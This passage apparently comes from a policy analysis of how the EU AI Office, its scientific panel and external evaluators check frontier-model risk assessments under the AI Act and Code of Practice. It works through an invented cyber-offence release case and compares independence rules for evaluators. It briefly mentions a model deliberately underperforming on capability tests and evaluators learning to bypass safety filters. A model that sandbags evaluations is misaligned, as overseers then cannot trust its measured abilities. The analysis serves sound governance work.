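Outside experts can fill part of the gap. In July the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, would become the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and support its testing and evaluation of models. His expertise suits the task well, but he is also on the Commission's list of scientific panel members, last updated on 5 November. The rules on panel members' independence concern ties to companies, so they do not clearly forbid holding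 both roles. The combination is still uncomfortable because Abate could vote on an alert that criticised work he had advised on, though he could easily abstain.

Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy and safety. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

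In September a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Both statements are about the law, and they are partly right because the Commission has extensive powers over models on the EU market. Neither addresses whether the AI Office has enough staff to use those powers.

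Members of the European Parliament disagree about what the problem is. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, believes that the legal powers exist but that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. He also wants clearer rules to discourage companies from acting irresponsibly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and criticised the Commission's working methods as too slow for AI.

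The staff shortage may also help explain why the Commission began with requests for information. The company does most of the work in answering a request, while an evaluation requires the AI Office or its experts to design the tests, run them and defend the results. With about 40 people, the Office can send questions to 30 companies in one day but could probably evaluate only a few of their models in a year.

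## Who checks which part of a provider's risk assessment

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so it can't examine every part of every risk assessment. External evaluators and the scientific panel can compensate only if they look at the parts the Office misses. A company's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release depends on several separate claims, and an outsider who confirms one of them may never look at the others.

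### Seven claims behind one release

In the invented cyber case, the company released its model with ordinary filters because it completed 47 of 100 simulated attacks, below the threshold of 50. That decision was sound only if all of these claims are true:

1. The company identified the right risks, including any beyond the four that the Code names.
2. The test measures the ability it names, so success in simulated attacks is a good guide to success against real networks.
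3. The model showed its full ability, and neither poor tools nor deliberate underperformance lowered the score.
4. The score is in the right tier. With a two-point safety margin the effective threshold is 48, so 47 belongs in the lower tier.
5. The tier boundary is justified, meaning the company has a good reason to draw the line at 50 and not at 30.
6. The safeguards work, even when users try to get around them.
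7. The remaining risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, the company should support each of these claims. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition distinguishes two qualities of a good test. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate within the test setting, and external validity if the result is a usable proxy for how the model behaves outside it. A bathroom scale that always shows the correct weight has internal validity, but it is a poor measure of fitness.

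### Who may check and who must

The table covers a company that has signed the Code. "Must" means the Code requires the company to have an external evaluator do the work, unless one of the exceptions applies.

| Claim | External evaluator, before release | Scientific panel, mainly after release | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company identified the right risks | May comment if the company shares its list | May check, from public sources and documents it obtains | May check, from the Model Report, at or after release |
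| The test measures the ability it names | Must use valid tests of its own, but need not review the company's | May check, from descriptions of the test | May check, from the Model Report or by running a different test, at or after release |
| The model showed its full ability | Must test, with the access the company gives | May check, from records of the test runs, but cannot demand the model | May check, from records or with access up to the weights, after release |
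| The score is in the right tier | May comment if the company shares its tiers | May check, if it obtains the Framework and the score | May check, by comparing the Framework with the Model Report, at or after release |
| The tier boundary is justified | May comment if the company shares its reasons | May check, if it obtains the Framework | May check, from the Framework, before release |
| The safeguards work | Must test, in more depth the more the release depends on them | May check, from documents and public reports of failures | May check, from documents or on the model itself, after release |
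| The remaining risk is acceptable | May give a view, but has no veto | May send an alert if the model poses a concrete risk | May check, from the Model Report, and the Commission may request measures, at or after release |

The table lists no check that the panel or the AI Office must carry out. The European Commission describes checking companies' compliance as one of the Office's tasks, but no rule obliges the Office to review a particular claim or approve a Model Report. After a qualified alert, the Office has to decide whether to act, but it can still choose which claims to look into.

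The Office can examine the tier boundary earliest. A company justifies its tiers in its Framework. It must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and then send it to the Office within five business days. For the release on 11 January 2027, the Office would therefore have the Framework about a week in advance, or much earlier if the company already had one for older models.

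The description of the tests may not arrive until the full Model Report does, on 1 February in this case. An official could therefore know for almost four weeks that the threshold is 50 without knowing what the 100 attacks consist of.

The panel can also influence companies without sending an alert. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of relevant information from the panel, including its public releases, when they identify risks. If the panel published a paper on a new kind of risk, signatories would have to consider it, though they could still conclude that their models did not pose that risk.

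### An accurate score from a poor test

In earlier versions of the cyber case, faulty tools made the score too low. Suppose instead that the tools worked, and that the company repeated the test several times and got about 47 each time, so the score is accurate.

The test leaves out the human help the model would have in the company's main scenario, in which a criminal gang with little expertise uses it to break into a hospital's network. A gang member could telephone the hospital's help desk to obtain a password, notice when the model was stuck, and tell it to try something else. The score measures how many attacks the model can complete by itself, but the danger depends on how much more the gang can do with the model than without it.

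A human uplift study, one of the evaluation methods the Code lists, measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Suppose a university team recruits 40 people with basic computer skills and gives each of them two days to break into a copy of a hospital network. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. In the group with the model, 14 people succeed, compared with 2 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand studies.

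This result doesn't contradict most of the company's claims. The company identified cyber offence as a risk, it gave the model good tools, and 47 is below 48. But the threshold of 50 is no longer justified, because it counts attacks the model completes alone. Lowering it to 40 would put this model in the upper tier, but only by luck, since another model might score 35 and help a gang just as much.

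A poor test can also overstate what a model can do. If nobody defended the simulated networks, the figure of 47 may be too high for the model acting alone against a hospital whose staff watch for intruders. Someone who reads the description of the test may notice both problems but can't tell from it which matters more.

#### Who could notice

The external evaluators have the first chance to notice the problem, because they work before the release. If they only rerun the company's 100 attacks, they will also get about 47, and their report will make the company's conclusion look stronger than it is. They are more likely to notice the problem if they design their own test around the gang scenario, but to do that they need to know the scenario and the company's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to a company's internal results and methods can help outsiders find blind spots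 and poorly calibrated thresholds. Here, two pages about the scenario could be more useful than access to the model's weights.

Once AI Office officials have the full Model Report, they could notice that the risk scenario includes human attackers but the test does not. The report must describe the tasks in each test, the results of the risk modelling and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. Officials could spot the mismatch by reading these parts together, but will miss it if they check only whether the score is below the threshold.

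Panel members have less information, because the public summary may not describe the test in any detail. A hearing with security firms could help if the firms had seen inexperienced criminals use the model successfully. The company might also learn this from its monitoring after release, for which the Code suggests sources such as known malware and public forums.

#### Who could prove it

Proving that criminals can use the model requires access to it and a group of people to try it. External evaluators have the model before release, but 20 business days is very little time to recruit 40 participants, build a copy of a hospital network and analyse the results. The study is easier after release. The public version, with its ordinary filters, is also the right one to test, because it is the one criminals would use.

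A university team might therefore need only a few ordinary accounts. However, the company's terms of use may forbid hacking, even of a copy, and the ban on retaliation protects only evaluators who have access under Measure 3.5. The AI Office does not have this problem because it can demand access and appoint experts to run the study. The panel itself cannot obtain the model, but its rules do not stop a member from running such a study at her own university.

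#### Who could act

The company must act first. Under Measure 7.6, it must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. One example is a development that undermines the external validity of its tests, and the university's study fits that description almost exactly. The company must then carry out a new full assessment, but the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

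If the company does nothing, the university's study gives the panel enough reason to send an alert. But the Commission would still need its own evaluation, which it could model on the study, before it could request mitigation.

The Commission would also have a harder case than in the version with faulty tools. In that version, the new score of 58 put the model in the upper tier, so the Commission could point to the safeguards that the company's own Framework required. In this one, the model is still in the lower tier as the company defines it. The Commission would have to show that the risk itself was a serious concern, or that the company had never properly justified its tiers, and the company could reply that it had followed its Framework exactly.

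A lasting solution would require a new test and a new threshold. For example, the company could put a model in the upper tier if the model raises beginners' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. This model raised it by 60, so it would need the strong safeguards. But the company would again choose both the test and the threshold, and no outsider would have to review either before the next release.

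### The argument that no outsider has to review

Outsiders must test a signatory's model for only two of the seven claims: that the model showed its full ability and that its safeguards work. The company's own reasoning is enough for the choice of risks, the tiers and the final judgement, unless someone chooses to question it.

The most serious gap is in checking whether a score means what the company takes it to mean, because good work elsewhere can hide this gap. An evaluator's confirmation of the score of 47 is real evidence, but a reader may easily take it as support for the whole assessment. An omitted risk is easier to spot because an outsider can compare the company's list of risks with its competitors' lists in an afternoon. Questioning a test requires understanding both the test and how real attacks work.

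The Code requires the company's tests to have external validity. The glossary suggests that a company can show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The list of what a Model Report must contain does not include a separate explanation of why a test predicts real harm, but the AI Office could ask for one, since signatories must be able to justify their choice of methods on request.

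Measure 8.1 requires each signatory to give someone inside the company the broader task of assuring its board, or another suitable body, that its risk processes are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses this measure, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

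Internal auditors can read everything, including the engineers' doubts about a test. But under the Code they assess whether the company's processes are adequate, so they could confirm that it has a sensible procedure for choosing tests without checking whether a particular test resembles a real attack. They report to the board, not the AI Office, though the Commission could request their reports.

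A shortage of standards makes outside review harder. In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith found that no standards existed to ensure the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. They listed internal validity, external validity and reproducibility among the qualities that evaluations need, and proposed an EU taskforce to uphold them. The final Code requires all three but doesn't say how closely a simulated attack must resemble a real one, and no single answer would suit every risk.

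The Commission has tried peer review as a check on evaluations themselves. An EU network of evaluators reviewed external assessments at a workshop in spring 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (2025). The Commission told EU lawmakers that the results would inform its rules on evaluations and that it planned no more workshops. The rules it adopted in July 2026 cover access to models and the choice of experts, but their provisions on evaluations do not mention peer review.

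The scientific panel may take up the subject. The European Commission says the panel's members discussed evaluations as one of the areas of initial work in November 2026, but it has not announced what that work will produce.

Guidance on how to show that a test predicts real harm could have more effect than its advisory status suggests. Under Measure 7.6, a company may have to update its Model Report if evaluation methods improve materially in a way that undermines its reasons for accepting a risk. If the panel published a convincing method for measuring how much a model helps inexperienced attackers, a company that had tested only what its model can do by itself would have to consider whether its conclusion still held. This would not require a vote of 31 members or an alert about any particular company.

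### Three independence rules

Each of the three groups that may check a company's work has its own rule on independence:

| | External evaluators | Panel members | Appointed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of whom | The company whose model they test, its subsidiaries and associates | Every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models |
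| Main test | No financial, operational or management dependence, and freedom from the company's control | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence | The Commission weighs shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments and contracts |
| Period | Not specified | The two-year term | The appointment, plus contracts over at least the previous 12 months |
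| Declaration of interests | Not required | Required and public | Required, but not necessarily public |
| Who decides | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | The Commission | The Commission, after which the company may object |

Suppose a testing firm earned a tenth of its income last year from a contract with the developer in the cyber case. The firm could probably test that developer's next model as an external evaluator, because a tenth of its income would hardly make it dependent on the developer. One of its employees could sit on the scientific panel, because the contract is with the firm. If the Commission considered appointing the firm as an expert, it would have to take the contract into account but could still appoint it.

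The three independence rules would treat a laboratory owned by a rival developer differently. Read literally, the Code's definition allows it to act as an external evaluator, because it depends on the rival and not on the company whose model it tests. In practice, few companies would give a competitor's laboratory access to an unreleased model. The other two rules require independence from every provider, so the Commission could hardly appoint the laboratory, and its employees' jobs at a provider's subsidiary would be hard to reconcile with a place on the panel.

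The Code guards mainly against evaluators who are too lenient, while the rules for panel members and appointed experts also guard against those who want to harm a competitor. This makes sense because a company can avoid a hostile evaluator by choosing another, but it cannot choose the panel or the Commission's experts.

It makes less sense to have the fewest safeguards for evaluators, who see the model first. The Code doesn't require a declaration from them, even though their reports could influence a release, while panel members' declarations are public even though those members may never see a confidential document. The AI Office plans to score evaluators' independence, and publishing the scores could narrow this difference.

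### When one person has two roles

Under the European Commission's Regulation on the panel, when a panel member also evaluates a model for the Commission, the Commission must consider whether the evaluation could affect the member's ability to carry out a panel task impartially. If so, it gives the panel task to someone else, and the member can go ahead with the evaluation. The Regulation does not address whether panel work could affect the member's impartiality as an evaluator.

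The Regulation does not require the Commission to consider the opposite danger, that the member who drafted the alert in the cyber case would want the tests to confirm her alert. The rule also covers only a "currently assigned task". She started the alert on her own initiative, so it was arguably never assigned to her, and it would be finished by the time of the evaluation.

The Commission could have the panel member explain her suspicions to the testers without running the tests or scoring the results herself. The evaluation would still benefit from her knowledge, and the company would have less reason to call it biased. A complete ban on combining the two roles would go too far, because the panel includes some of the few independent people in Europe who can evaluate a frontier model.

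The AI Office also has overlapping roles. It receives the panel's alerts and runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre. It may also dismiss a member who breaches the rules on independence or fails to keep a declaration of interests up to date.

The Office has no obvious reason to protect the companies it supervises, and a secretariat close to the enforcement work can tell members which questions matter. The conflict arises when an alert suggests that the Office overlooked something. The Office could not lawfully dismiss a member for sending an embarrassing alert, but it could examine that member's declaration more closely than other members' declarations. The Commission can also decline to renew a member's two-year term, and the Regulation does not list the grounds for doing so.

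A small change would reduce this conflict: the Joint Research Centre could handle alerts and conflicts of interest, while the AI Office supported the panel's other tasks. The Regulation makes the two bodies jointly responsible for the secretariat but does not prescribe how they divide the work. The separation would be incomplete because both belong to the Commission, but the officials managing an alert would not be colleagues of those criticised in it.

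### Complementary checks or self-declaration

The three arrangements can complement one another. External evaluators can test a model before release, panel members can raise a concern without waiting for the Office to ask, and the Commission can force a company to answer. When the score was too low because of faulty tools, each had a realistic chance of helping to correct it.

How much protection these checks give depends on whether they fail independently. If the panel, the evaluators and the AI Office each have a 30% chance of missing a problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if all three accept the company's choice of test, they will all miss whatever that test fails to detect, and the chance that all three miss the problem could be close to 30%. The same could happen if the panel recommended a benchmark that the Office and the evaluators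 then adopted. Common methods make results easier to compare, but someone should still use a different method.

The November 2026 open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain is more critical of the current system. Its main complaint, in Uuk's summary, is that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

No outsider has to review a provider's choice of risks, its risk tiers or its final judgement. Most companies with the most advanced models have signed the Code, which requires them to have outsiders test the model's abilities and safeguards unless an exception applies. The company usually chooses these evaluators and decides how much access they get.

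The letter's two examples of claims that the EU should verify, computing use and evaluation results, also differ in how conclusively they can be checked. Records of the training run can largely settle a company's claim about computing use, which helps determine whether the stricter rules apply to its model. Rerunning an evaluation is less conclusive because it checks only the number, and verification also needs to cover what the result means. If the EU had built the capacity the letter asks for and used it only to rerun tests, it would have confirmed the score of 47 and left the hospital just as exposed.

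Companies object that more checking would duplicate work and expose trade secrets. They have a point about duplication, because running the same 100 attacks a third time would occupy scarce experts and teach them almost nothing. Security is a real concern too. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters learn how to get around those filters, and that a leak would help attackers. Leaked test questions could also end up in the training data of later models and make their scores less meaningful. interface proposed overseeing and accrediting evaluators partly so that companies would feel confident sharing sensitive information with them.

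These objections are weakest for the part of the assessment that outsiders check least. A reviewer who asks whether a test fits the scenario, or why the threshold is 50, needs the scenario, a description of the test and the company's reasoning. The AI Office receives most of this material anyway, and she could read it in a supervised room. She does not need the model's weights or another run of the attacks. Her review would not duplicate anyone's work, because no other outsider has to do it.

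A better objection is that experts may disagree about what a test shows. Victims often keep real attacks secret, so there is little evidence to check a simulation against, and a strict reviewer could find fault with any test. That is a good reason not to give reviewers a veto, but it does not justify leaving the question out of external evaluations. The AI Office could encourage evaluators to say briefly in their reports whether they think the company's test fits its risk scenario. The company could disagree, as it already can with an evaluator's score, but the Office would at least know the test was in dispute.
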